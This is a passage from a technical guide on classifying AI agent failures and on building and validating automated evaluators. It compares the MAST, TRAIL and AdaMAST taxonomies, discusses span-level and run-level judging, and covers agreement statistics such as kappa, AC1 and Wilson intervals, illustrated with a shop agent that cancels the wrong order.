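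The paper reports another kappa, 0.79, from a test on two systems and two benchmarks that were not used to build the taxonomy. The introduction gives this number directly after the LLM annotator's 0.77, as if it also measured that annotator, but according to Section 3.4 it comes from an additional round of human labeling. Section 3.4 is more detailed and probably right. If so, the 0.79 is good evidence that people can apply the definitions to unfamiliar systems, but it doesn't measure how well the LLM annotator does on them.

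A MAST label marks an error somewhere in a run, but the run may still succeed. In ChatDev, the annotator found incorrect verification in 20% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones. Not recognizing when to stop appeared in none of the successful runs and 10% of the failed ones, so it may be a better warning sign. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 10 successful and 20 failed runs, which are too small to rank the error types by how dangerous they are. Still, a team that raised an alarm at every MAST label would flag many successful runs.

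The taxonomy guided one successful repair. In some ChatDev runs, the agent playing the chief product officer ended discussions before the chief executive had agreed, which counts as disobeying its role. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role instructions so that only the superior agent could end a conversation. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, or from 8 tasks to 11. This is an increase of 9.4 percentage points, though the paper reports it as 9.4%.

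The same revision also told the reviewing agents to look for unusual cases, so it's unclear which instruction helped. A bigger change, sending work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent approved it, brought the total to 13 tasks. Redesigns don't always help, though. Rearranging the agents in another system significantly improved results on mathematics problems with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4.

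### Symptoms, causes and missing abilities

In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that MAST can tell a developer that an agent repeats its steps, but not what to change, so they sort failures by root cause instead. They collected 307 failures from ten workflows on Dify and Coze, platforms where users assemble agents from ready-made blocks.

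In this taxonomy, a failure can start within a single agent (e.g. from a poor prompt or a gap in the model's knowledge), in the structure that connects the blocks (e.g. from a missing check on inputs), or in the platform itself (e.g. from a service outage). Most of the 307 failures started within an agent. Each cause comes with a suggested repair.

Knowing the cause of a failure helps a lot in repairing it. When Ma and colleagues gave an automatic repair system the location of the error, it fixed 34.9% of the failures, and 66.8% when they also gave it the cause. But causes are hard to identify. A language model given both the taxonomy and the location of the error named the right cause only 45.6% of the time.

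Li and colleagues record who or what was responsible for each failure, which of 65 types it belongs to, when in the work it arose, and which of the agent's abilities it involved. They illustrate this with a failed tool call, which a taxonomy of symptoms would label the same way whatever the cause. If the agent made up a wrong argument, the label is tool misuse, and the agent is responsible. If the request was valid but the outside service was down, it is an external failure. If the service sent back a malformed response and the agent didn't check it, responsibility is mixed.

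*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz et al., ICML 2026) classifies failures by the abilities that agents lack. It draws on about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks, including τ²-Bench. Its categories are failures in planning and acting, in monitoring, and in evaluating the outcome. Each failure type corresponds to skills such as self-correction or keeping track of the current state. The taxonomy is meant to improve model training, so it is probably more useful to a company that trains models than to one that only builds on them.

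Suppose the shop agent sends the same refund request five times, gets an error each time and gives up. Going by the published definitions, the labels would probably be these:

| Taxonomy | Basis for sorting | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Visible behavior | Step repetition |
| Ma and colleagues | Root cause | Service unavailability if the payment service was down; poor prompt design if the instructions didn't cover refund errors |
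| Li and colleagues | Responsibility, type, stage and ability | External tool failure if the service was down; a failure of self-regulation if the agent ignored a useful error message |
| TRACE | Missing ability | Monitoring failure |

All of these labels can be correct at once, but counts based on different taxonomies can't be meaningfully combined. It makes sense to store what happened and why it happened in separate fields. Whoever reads the trace can fill in the first immediately, while the second may have to wait for the payment service's logs or an attempt to reproduce the error.

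A taxonomy also depends on where its failures come from. Li and colleagues collected 1,196 failures from GitHub and 397 from research papers. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases and 2.8% of those from papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1%, respectively. People file bug reports when they notice that something is broken, so a list built from GitHub probably underrepresents silent failures.

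MAST was built from conversations between agents and has the opposite gap: it contains no type for a service outage. Li and colleagues counted 63% of the GitHub failures as belonging to types with no counterpart in MAST. They also examined 50 failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. All 14 MAST types had at least one counterpart in their list, though MAST makes finer distinctions in how agents coordinate.

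### A published list or one's own

A general list like MAST has disadvantages for the shop. Cancelling the kettle could count as disobeying the task, as a mismatch between reasoning and action, or as missing verification, since the agent never compared the kettle with the request. The label *wrong item* points to the repair more directly than any of these. Two other MAST types, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, can't occur in a system with one agent.

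Several of the researchers who built MAST now argue for tailored taxonomies. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) describe AdaMAST, in which language models build a taxonomy from the traces of one system. They measured the similarity of two taxonomies by dividing the number of failure types that both share by the number that appear in either. The average across six fields was 0.14, and it rose to 0.50 when they mapped the types to broad families of failure. Agents in different fields thus seem to share general weaknesses, but the specific failures, which a team has to repair, are mostly different.

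The same paper compares tailored lists with MAST directly. Coding agents paused during their work to check themselves against a list of failure types, on a benchmark of 50 software repairs:

| | Claude Code | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 64.0% | 50% |
| Check without a list | not tested | 60% |
| Check with MAST | 67.3% | 68% |
| Check with a tailored list | 70.7% | 70% |

For SWE-agent, the gap between MAST and the tailored list is one task. For Claude Code, which attempted every task three times, it is five attempts out of 150. Both gaps are too small to show which list works better. When a model used the lists to pick the best of five attempts at command-line tasks, the tailored lists also did better, by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points.

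In a further test, closer to how teams diagnose failures, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues had four language models label the expert-annotated traces of the TRAIL dataset, once with TRAIL's own hand-made categories and once with a tailored list. The models' agreement with the experts on broad areas of failure, measured by kappa, was 0.52 with TRAIL's categories and 0.68 with the tailored list. Overall, the evidence favors tailored lists, but a team without time to build one loses less by using MAST than the small overlap between fields would suggest.

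The main advantage of a published list is that it makes agents easier to compare. A company that runs ten agents may want to know which one most often skips its checks, and it needs labels that mean the same thing for all ten. It can get most of this consistency by building failure types from each agent's own traces and recording which broad published category each type falls under. For example, *unchecked rule* could go under MAST's "no or incomplete verification". It is better to consult the published list after the first round of notes, so that it helps reviewers find gaps without influencing their first reading of the traces.

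Tailored lists also need updating. A new prompt or model can remove one type of failure and create another, so Langfuse recommends repeating the analysis after every significant change. If the shop splits *wrong item* into two types in March, its February counts can't be compared with later ones unless someone relabels the old runs, as Li and colleagues did each time they changed their definitions. Other types soon disappear from the list because they are easy to fix. In Langfuse's example, the plan was to fix five of the eight types by changing the prompt, and only two seemed worth an automated evaluator.

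## Designing an automated evaluator

The shop's taxonomy now has three types of failure: *wrong item*, *unchecked rule* and failing to ask. To detect them automatically, the shop has to decide for each type whether to use code or a language model as the evaluator, how much of the run each verdict covers, what evidence the evaluator receives and what form the verdict takes.

### Fixed rule or LLM judge

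A fixed rule is the better choice when code can read the answer from the trace. For example, a program can detect some cases of *unchecked rule* by looking for an earlier `get_rules` span in the same run whenever the agent cancels an order. This check would have caught the cancellation of the made-to-order rug. It would have missed the agent that told a customer she had 60 days to return a coat, because code can't easily tell which sentences in an answer state a shop rule. An LLM judge can identify those sentences. *Wrong item* also needs a judge, because the evaluator has to recognize that "the light I ordered" may be a desk lamp.

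A rule can also compare the agent's whole sequence of actions with an expected one. *Trajectory accuracy scorers*, from the documentation for the agent framework Mastra, describes a scorer in code that matches steps and their order exactly, and another that asks a language model whether the steps were appropriate. Exact matching suits agents that must follow a fixed procedure, but if it compares only tool names, it would pass the shop run, because the agent followed the right sequence of listing the orders, looking one up, reading the rules and cancelling, but used the wrong order number.

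Fixed rules can outperform an LLM judge if enough work goes into preparing the data. *AgentTriage* (2026) describes a security tool that converts the records of five agent systems into a common format, links related events and diagnoses each run with fixed rules, typically in 6 to 12 milliseconds. On its main measure, "grounded joint diagnosis", the tool scored 0.858, against 0.683 for an LLM judge given the same evidence and output format. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.092 to 0.258, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the tool's developers ran the comparison, and security policies are easier to write as rules than customers' wishes are.

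### How much of the run, and which evidence

An evaluator can judge the final answer, a turn (one customer message and everything the agent does before replying), a single span or the whole run.

| Unit | Suited to | Result on the shop run |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Tone, format, completeness | Passes, because the answer is what the customer hoped to read |
| Turn | Long conversations in which one request goes wrong | Same as the whole run, which has only one turn |
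| Span | Malformed calls, misread tool results | Catches the error only if the judge also gets the customer's message |
| Whole run | Repeated calls, abandoned plans, missing steps | Can catch the error by comparing the request with the order record |

Verdicts on whole runs can hide large differences between agents. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) collected runs of models carrying out scientific tasks. An LLM judge rated 88.6% of GPT-5.4's runs and 83.9% of Claude Opus 4.6's as successful, yet Claude averaged 2.5 errors and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.08. Claude evidently recovered from most of its errors, but a team may still want to know about them because they waste time and money and the agent may not recover next time.

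The evidence a judge receives matters as much as the unit it evaluates. A judge needs the tool arguments and results as well as the messages to detect the kettle error. It also needs the shop's rules to identify the rug's cancellation as an error.

Even the full transcript can be misleading. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to schedule an event, email a friend, and reschedule if he couldn't come. The agent waited for a reply, got none and stopped. A judge working from the transcript noticed that a 180-second wait had ended after about three real seconds, and concluded that the agent had given up too early. The judge then opened a configuration file and a console log, which showed that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated time and that the test environment had never sent the friend's reply, so the fault lay with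 the environment.

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a similar case from programming, where an agent's code change can conflict with the change that installs the hidden tests. The transcript shows an ordinary test failure, and only the test system's records reveal the conflict. For the shop, the equivalent evidence is the state of both orders before and after the run.

A judge can also receive reference notes on what a correct run looks like. The notes given to benchmark judges often reveal a great deal. In the prompts that Raj and colleagues reproduce, the judge for AgentRx receives the correct sequence of tool calls, and the judge for Who&When, a dataset of failed multi-agent runs, receives the correct final answer. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would perform on a live service that has neither. The shop can instead write a note for each kind of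 request, for instance that a cancellation must concern the product the customer named.

### TRAIL

The most informative test of unit and evidence uses *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 148 labeled traces from agents working on two benchmarks. Most come from GAIA, where a manager agent passed web searches to a search agent. About 30 come from SWE-bench, where a single agent tried to fix reported bugs in real software. Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors.

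Four annotators with experience in software debugging went through the traces span by span and labeled 841 errors, or between five and six per trace. For each error they recorded the span, the category, the evidence and the impact. The taxonomy has more than 20 categories in three groups. Reasoning errors include invented facts and misread tool results, system execution errors include timeouts and missing access keys, and planning errors include drifting from the goal and calling a tool too often. Bad formatting and failure to follow instructions make up 42% of all the labels.

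Each model received a whole trace with the taxonomy and had to list every error, naming both the span and the category. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 18.3% on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-bench. The paper's headline figure of 11% is close to the unweighted average of these two scores, and weighting by the number of traces would give about 16%. Three of the eight models could not process the SWE-bench traces, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens. Scores tended to fall as traces got longer.

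A simple guess is a useful baseline for an evaluator. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reduced the task to finding one labeled step in each of 143 TRAIL traces. Always guessing the middle step was right for 10% of the GAIA traces and 3% of the SWE-bench traces. GPT-4o, an older model, received each step's name, status and attributes but never named the exact step, though it came within two steps of it in 18% of traces.

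TRAIL's labels have weaknesses too. Reviewers checked 63 traces and changed the labels on slightly more than 5% of the spans, which the paper presents as high agreement between annotators. But the reviewers started from existing labels, and most spans contain no error, so this is weaker evidence of agreement than a kappa between independent annotators. The annotators also didn't check facts against sources outside the trace, so a judge that looked up a claim and correctly found it false could get no credit.

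### Judging span by span

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits traces into individual model and tool calls. It checks whether the model followed its instructions and reasoned soundly in each call, and whether each tool call did its job. Other checks cover the whole run, such as whether the agent kept to its plan and whether its tools found what the task required. Most checks produce a score from 1 to 5 and an explanation.

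They compared this system, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, to GPT-5.4 reading each trace in one go:

| | GAIA, whole trace | GAIA, their system | SWE-bench, whole trace | SWE-bench, their system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.292 | 0.823 | 0.070 | 0.860 |
| Location and category | 0.146 | 0.616 | 0.014 | 0.638 |
| Category F1 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.698 |

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both $P$ and $R$ are high. Category F1 measures whether the evaluator found the right types of error in a trace, regardless of where it placed them.

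An example from GAIA shows why Madvil and colleagues use both span-level and run-level checks. An agent had to find two airflow figures from a YouTube video. Its searches turned up nothing relevant, several attempts to scroll down a page failed, and in the end it made up both figures. Annotators had marked four errors:

| Error | Span-level checks | Run-level checks |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found nothing relevant | Missed | Caught: the tools covered none of the request |
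| Too many calls to a failing tool | Missed | Caught: the agent did not adapt after repeated errors |
| Malformed arguments in a scroll call | Caught: the tool returned an error | Missed |
| Made-up figures | Caught | Caught |

When an agent keeps repeating a search, each call may look sensible by itself, so the error is visible only across the run. But a judge of the whole run can easily overlook malformed arguments in a single call.

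The evidence that the span-level evaluation caught the made-up figures is weaker than the table suggests. In the full trace in the paper's appendix, the final answer gets 2 out of 5 for reasoning, but the explanation describes it favorably as meeting all format and content requirements. The explanation for an earlier span is also favorable, describing the agent as "responsibly" providing approximate values. A developer who read only these explanations would not learn that the figures were invented, although the run-level check on planning reports this explicitly.

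The large gains in location also need careful interpretation. Madvil and colleagues define the location score as the share of flagged spans that match a labeled one. This is precision, so it doesn't count missed errors. If a trace has six labeled spans and the evaluator flags one of them and nothing else, it scores 100%.

Papers may not all compute TRAIL's scores in the same way. Raj and colleagues define the score for naming both an error's location and its category as recall, while Madvil and colleagues define it as precision. Either definition leaves out one type of mistake, which is false alarms for recall and missed errors for precision.

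The scores for whole traces look odd if they measure precision. By TRAIL's counts, 39% of the GAIA spans and 19% of the SWE-bench spans contain a labeled error, so flagging spans at random should give location scores of roughly 0.39 and 0.19. GPT-5.4 scored below both. It may often have cited the wrong identifier, such as that of a parent span, or the published definition of the score may not match the calculation. If it cited the wrong identifiers, part of the gain would come from the system already having the identifier of the span it is judging.

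Category F1 is a safer basis for comparison because it penalizes both missed and wrong categories. It rose by 26% on GAIA and 38% on SWE-bench, while the location score rose almost threefold and twelvefold. But this comparison is also imperfect, because the system doesn't use TRAIL's categories and a language model had to translate its findings into them. Madvil and colleagues argue that this put their system at a disadvantage, since the other judges had the categories in their prompts. They may be right, but the translation could also have helped their system by assigning a likely category to a vague finding. Madvil and colleagues also work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software.

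Independent results with newer models suggest that the problem remains difficult. Patronus AI's *TRAIL* leaderboard lists no result after May 2025, but Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the dataset with tools for reading the trace file piece by piece. In one pass, GPT-5.5 correctly located and categorized 14.3% of the labeled errors, and Opus 4.8 did so for 13.3%. After three more passes, in which the models were told to search the parts they had covered least, the figures were 20.7% and 15.2%. In three repeats of the Opus test, the final figure was between 18.2% and 19.7%.

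The extra passes raised Opus 4.8's category F1 from 0.482 to 0.543 and its average cost per trace from $1.59 to $3.43. Taking a majority vote among four independent answers cost $6.52 per trace and lowered F1 to 0.430. More thorough reading therefore seems a better use of money than more votes, at least on long traces.

Annotation errors limit how well any judge can score on TRAIL. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which the agent made the same malformed call four times. The annotators marked the error on the tool call in two cases and on the model call that had produced the bad arguments in the other two. Annotators also labeled another agent's search as a repeat, although the agent had sensibly shortened a query that found nothing.

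There is a good case for combining span-level and run-level checks, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Madvil and colleagues compared complete systems, so their results don't separate the effect of splitting up the trace from that of better questions or more model calls. A sensible design for the shop is to give a judge each call that changes an order, along with the customer's request and the relevant records. A cheaper check of the whole run can look for repeated or missing steps.

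### Verdicts and rubrics

The middle of a 1-to-5 scale is often unclear, although the scale seems to hold more information than pass or fail. In the trace about airflow figures, the reasoning check gave a 3 both to a call with malformed arguments and to an honest, well-organized report that the search had found nothing, so any threshold would have to treat the two alike.

Madvil and colleagues use a threshold to turn scores into pass/fail verdicts. By default, they fail the whole run if any span fails, which is too strict for many purposes. They found 44 TRAIL traces that annotators had rated at least 3.5 out of 5 overall despite labeled errors. Three of these had a perfect overall rating, including one whose only labeled error was a missing formatting tag.

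A team that uses pass/fail verdicts has to state in the rubric what separates a pass from a fail. People can then apply the same criterion, and the team can calculate recall and precision directly. Scores are more useful for deciding which runs a person should read first. A team can use a separate field to record how serious a failure is, as TRAIL's annotators did with low, medium and high impact.

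An automated evaluator can use one broad rubric or a separate judge for each type of failure. A broad rubric needs only one call to the model, but the model has to distinguish between similar types. TRAIL, for example, has separate categories for deviating from the task and not following instructions. In one trace, annotators gave both labels to a span in which the agent had skipped a search.

A broad judge can still sort failures fairly well. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) tested an automatic classifier on 125 failures caused by "skills", packages of instructions that developers add to an agent. The classifier matched a human audit on the broad category in 93.6% of cases and on the exact type in 88.8%. Most of its mistakes confused neighboring types. It was less accurate on 182 runs in which a skill had made the agent slower or more expensive, getting the exact type right in 73%. These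 errors often occurred because a run had several causes at once.

If each failure type has its own judge, each judge answers one yes-or-no question, and the team can correct one without changing the others. The cost grows with the number of types, and the judges miss failures that fit no type. The shop could use narrow judges for its most harmful failures and run a broad judge on a sample of traces to look for new types.

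A pass/fail rubric for *wrong item* might read:

| Part | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent act on the order or product that the customer meant? |
| Evidence | Use the customer's messages, the order records, and the arguments and result of every call that changed an order. |
| Fail | The agent changed an item, and the messages and records together show that the customer meant a different one. |
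| Pass | Every changed item matches the request, even if the customer used another word for it. Also pass if the agent looked up a wrong item but did not change it. |
| Other failures | Do not fail a run here because the request fits two items and the agent did not ask, or because the agent broke a shop rule. |
| Cannot tell | The trace does not show which product the agent changed. |
| Answer | Quote the customer's words for the item and the product name from the record. Name the span where the agent first chose the wrong item. Then give the verdict. |

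For the shop run, the judge should quote "lamp" and "kettle", name the model call at step 2 and fail the run. If the instrumentation had not recorded tool arguments and results, the right verdict would be "cannot tell", so that the shop would know data was missing. Labeled examples in the prompt may also help, as they did for MAST's annotator.

Requiring quotations guards against verdicts that are correct for the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* asked agents to find known defects in benchmark tasks. Counting every defective task that an agent flagged, rather than only those where it identified the actual defect, overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points.

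Code can check some of the judge's work. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of failures in AI research agents, the judge writes its reports under a fixed rubric. A program checks each report's structure and figures and sends faulty reports back for another attempt. The shop could similarly reject any verdict that cites a nonexistent span or quotes words that aren't in the trace. This would catch invented evidence, though it wouldn't prove that the verdict is right.

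### Judges that run code

A judge with its own copy of the system can run a program to see what it does, rather than having to infer this from reading. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang used AutoTriage, a judge that examines why coding agents failed benchmark tasks, to test how much this helps. AutoTriage decides whether the agent was at fault or the task was defective, for example because of an ambiguous description, an unreliable test or a broken environment. The distinction matters for training as well as diagnosis, because penalizing a model for failing an impossible task teaches it the wrong thing.

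Hu and colleagues tried three models as judges, with three levels of access. At the lowest level, the judge received only text. At the middle level, it worked as an agent that could read files but not run anything. At the highest, it could run code and tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment). GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox did best, agreeing with human labels at a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators.

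That is close to human performance, but it is the best result from nine set-ups on one software benchmark, so it would probably be somewhat lower on new failures. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* reports human agreement above 0.84 for 158 failures from two benchmarks. How much running code helped also depended on the model, so a team can't assume a sandbox will improve its judge.

Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failure to the task and gave plausible arguments for excusing the agent instead of finding the cause. Such arguments are hard to dismiss because tasks often are defective. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work.

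The shop could face the same problem. A lenient judge might excuse the agent for cancelling the kettle because the customer didn't give an order number, although the records showed which order she meant. To measure this bias, the shop should test the judge on runs with a defective tool or an ambiguous request, as well as runs where the agent was plainly at fault.

The shop's judge would need to query the order database rather than run software tests. It should have read-only access so that it can't cancel anything itself, and it should preferably query a copy saved when the run ended. If the shop restores the kettle order before the judge runs, the live database won't show the mistake.

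### A ready-made detector

Some agent frameworks include evaluators of this kind. Strands Agents, a toolkit from Amazon Web Services, has evaluators, which score a run, and detectors, which look for the reasons it failed. According to Strands Agents' *Detectors*, a team can set diagnosis to start automatically whenever a test case fails. Diagnosing only failed cases saves money, but the detector never runs on a silent failure that the evaluator passes.

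Strands Agents' *Failure Detection* describes the first step of diagnosis, in which a language model compares each span with a taxonomy of more than 20 categories of failure, from timeouts to made-up tool results. For every span it flags, the model returns the span's identifier and one or more categories, each with a piece of evidence and the model's own estimate of its confidence, between 0 and 1. The team can discard findings with a confidence below 0.5 (the default), 0.75 or 0.9. The documentation reports no test of whether findings with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, or of how many failures the detector misses.

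Sessions longer than about 200,000 tokens don't fit into the model's context, so the detector splits them into chunks that overlap by five spans. It analyzes each chunk separately and merges the results. If a span appears in two chunks, the detector keeps the higher confidence for each category. The overlap helps when a cause and its effect are close together. But if the customer named the lamp 60 spans before the cancellation, the chunk with the cancellation may not contain her request.

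Malformed model output is a greater worry, because the detector reports no findings for a chunk when it can't read the model's response. This keeps one bad response from stopping the whole analysis, but it also makes a chunk that the detector failed to analyze look the same as one without failures. Wu's diagnostic program had the same flaw when it recorded blocked, empty results as normal. A team using the detector should log unreadable responses separately.

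The next stage identifies the causes of the failures. Strands Agents' *Root Cause Analysis* takes the list of failures, or runs detection itself if it isn't given one. It separates primary failures from the failures they caused and recommends a fix, such as changing the agent's instructions or a tool's description. Strands Agents' *Session Diagnosis* combines both stages in a single call and by default uses the same model, Claude Sonnet, for both. If the model misses a failure during detection, the second stage won't diagnose it.

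## Testing an evaluator against human raters

The shop has a rubric for *wrong item*, but it still has to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. Most of the work is choosing and labeling the sample before calculating any results, because a poor sample or careless labels make the comparison worthless.

### Drawing and labeling the sample

The sample needs enough failures to measure recall, the share of failures that the evaluator catches. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on attempts to resolve merge conflicts, which arise when two programmers change the same code. In one set, the judge agreed with the human label on 17 of 20 cases (85%), but it accepted two of the four bad resolutions. The paper reports a recall of 93.8% for this set because it measures the share of good resolutions that the judge accepted. A team looking for failures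 should check which outcome a published recall refers to.

If 2% of the shop's runs fail, 100 random runs will contain about two failures. The shop therefore has to add runs that are more likely to have failed, such as those that led to a complaint or that the judge flagged. It also needs a random sample of the runs that the judge passed, to find out what the judge misses. The shop should record how each run was chosen so that it can weight the results.

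The raters shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, which could sway them. In most cases they should see the same evidence as the judge, so that a disagreement reflects a difference in judgment. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, had three experts label 100 runs. The experts received the judge's instructions, the criteria for success and the changes to the database, but not the verdicts. The shop might also want to give raters the full order database once, to find out how many failures the judge can't detect from the evidence it gets.

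At least two people should label each run independently, and the team should measure their agreement before they discuss anything, because after a discussion they will agree on almost everything, whether or not the rubric is clear. In *OSWorld-Pro*, a dataset of labeled steps by agents that operate a desktop computer, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that having a reviewer comment on each annotator's labels worked poorly. A single task took 5 to 20 hours to annotate, and reviewers found it hard to give comprehensive feedback. The team instead had the reviewer label the task alone before seeing the annotator's labels, with the differences highlighted. They also used the reviewer's first labels to measure human agreement.

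Next, the raters settle their disagreements and write down each decision with its reason. The shop then divides the labeled runs into two parts. It uses one part to improve the judge's prompt and leaves the other untouched for testing the final prompt. If someone rewrites the prompt until the judge gets 50 runs right, the judge will probably do better on those 50 than on new ones. Very similar runs, such as two conversations about the same faulty product page, belong in the same part. If the shop changes the prompt after seeing the test result, it needs new test runs.

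The test part usually has to be larger than the tuning part. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that generates several candidate evaluators and picks those that best match a person's grades. In one trial, the tool used only 16 graded summaries of medical conversations to choose evaluators. On the full set of 84, the chosen evaluators caught 9 of the 27 bad summaries. The tool could choose evaluators with 16 grades, but that was far too few to show how well they worked.

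### Agreement, recall and their intervals

In the earlier example of 100 runs, the shop's judge agreed with the humans on 89%. A judge that passes every run would agree with them on 80%, but its recall would be zero. Its kappa would also be zero, because 80% is the agreement expected from such a judge by chance.

Besides the judge for agents, Ma, Feng and colleagues tested one that checks whether their benchmark's simulated user behaved plausibly. It agreed with a human on 77% of runs, which they call high, but a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 90%, because the human passed 90 of the 100 runs. The judge caught four of the ten runs the human failed, and its kappa was 0.14.

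Recall is more informative than agreement, but it needs an interval. The shop's recall of 60% comes from 20 failures, and another 20 could easily give a different result. For a share $\hat p$ observed in $n$ cases, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 12 of 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the judge may miss most failures or fewer than a quarter of them. The false-alarm rate, 3 of 80, has an interval of about 1% to 10%. If the shop had caught 60 of 100 failures, the interval for recall would be 50% to 69%. A new prompt that catches 14 of the same 20 failures is therefore not clearly better than the old one.

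A team that knows both rates can also correct the failure rate that its judge reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 for this purpose. If the judge flags a share $q$ of runs and has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $a$, the estimated share of real failures is

$$\frac{q - a}{r - a}$$

For the shop, this gives (0.15 − 0.0375) / (0.60 − 0.0375) = 0.20, the rate the humans found. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set, for example ten cases of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. By their variance formula, the shop would get the most precise estimate of its failure rate if about 40% of its labeled runs were failures, twice their share of all runs.

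The correction can produce impossible rates when there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checked whether recommended products and films were in a catalog. Three of the four corrected rates for films were negative because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels.

### Rare failures, kappa and AC1

Kappa falls when failures become rare, even if the judge is as good as before. The table keeps the shop judge's recall at 60% and its false-alarm rate at 3.75%, and changes only the share of runs that fail:

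| Runs that fail | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | AC1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 71% | 0.62 | 0.85 | 80% |
| 5% | 94% | 89% | 0.49 | 0.94 | 46% |
| 1% | 96% | 95% | 0.21 | 0.96 | 14% |

When almost every run is sound, two raters who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. This leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, which is what kappa measures, so a few false alarms lower kappa sharply. The kappas of two judges are therefore not comparable if the judges were tested on services with very different failure rates.

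Kappa is almost uninformative when nearly all the labels are the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports two raters who agreed on 98 of 100 cases but had a kappa of 0, because one of them answered yes every time. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), one answer made up 99.3% of the labels on one question, and human raters agreed 99% of the time with an average kappa of only 0.17.

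Many researchers respond by reporting another measure, Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_g}{1 - p_g}, \qquad p_g = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $\pi$ is the average of the two raters' failure rates. Gwet assumes that raters guess on some cases, with either label equally likely, and are certain about the rest. If nearly all their labels are the same, the formula gives a low estimate of how often they guessed, and therefore of how often they agreed by chance.

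*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends AC1 for general use. Three people classified 57 medical trials, nearly all of which had assigned treatments to individuals rather than whole communities. The raters agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had done so, but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88.

Vach and Gerke (2023) disagree in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that $p_g$ is the rate at which two independent raters with the same failure rate would *disagree*, which is an odd quantity to subtract from agreement. As a result, AC1 can be high even when the two sets of labels are unrelated. For example, the shop's judge that passes everything gets an AC1 of 0.76.

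Vach and Gerke have the better argument when it comes to testing failure detectors. In the table, AC1 rises from 0.85 to 0.96 while precision drops from 80% to 14%. Kappa at least falls as precision does. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) calls its classifier's AC1 of 0.843 "outstanding", although the classifier found only 15 of the 29 cases in one category. AC1 is easier to defend as a supplementary figure when two human raters hardly ever disagree about a very rare event, but it doesn't show that they can recognize the event when it happens.

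The usual verbal labels for kappa are not suitable for AC1. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same psychiatric ratings. On a scale made for kappa, the first value would be labelled "moderate" agreement and the second "substantial". The safest practice is to publish the four counts (failures caught, failures missed, false alarms and sound runs passed) so that readers can calculate any measure they like.

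### Weighting the results

Because the sample contains extra failures, the shop has to weight its results. Suppose the judge flags 600 of 10,000 runs in a week, and people label 100 of the flagged runs and 200 of the others:

| Judge's verdict | Runs in the week | Runs labeled | Failures among the labeled runs | Estimated failures in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 600 | 100 | 50 | 300 |
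| Pass | 9,400 | 200 | 4 | 188 |

Without weights, recall seems to be 50 of 54, or 93%. But each labeled run that the judge passed represents 47 runs, while each one it flagged represents six. Weighted recall is therefore 300 of 488, or 61%. Weighting also lowers the false-alarm rate from 20% to 3%. Precision is 50% either way, because it is calculated only from flagged runs, which all have the same weight.

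The weighted recall depends heavily on the four failures among the passed runs. With two failures instead of four, the estimate would be 76%, and with seven it would be 48%. The Wilson formula doesn't apply to weighted counts, but the shop can get an interval by resampling. A program repeatedly draws 100 labeled flagged runs and 200 labeled passed runs, with replacement, and recalculates recall each time.

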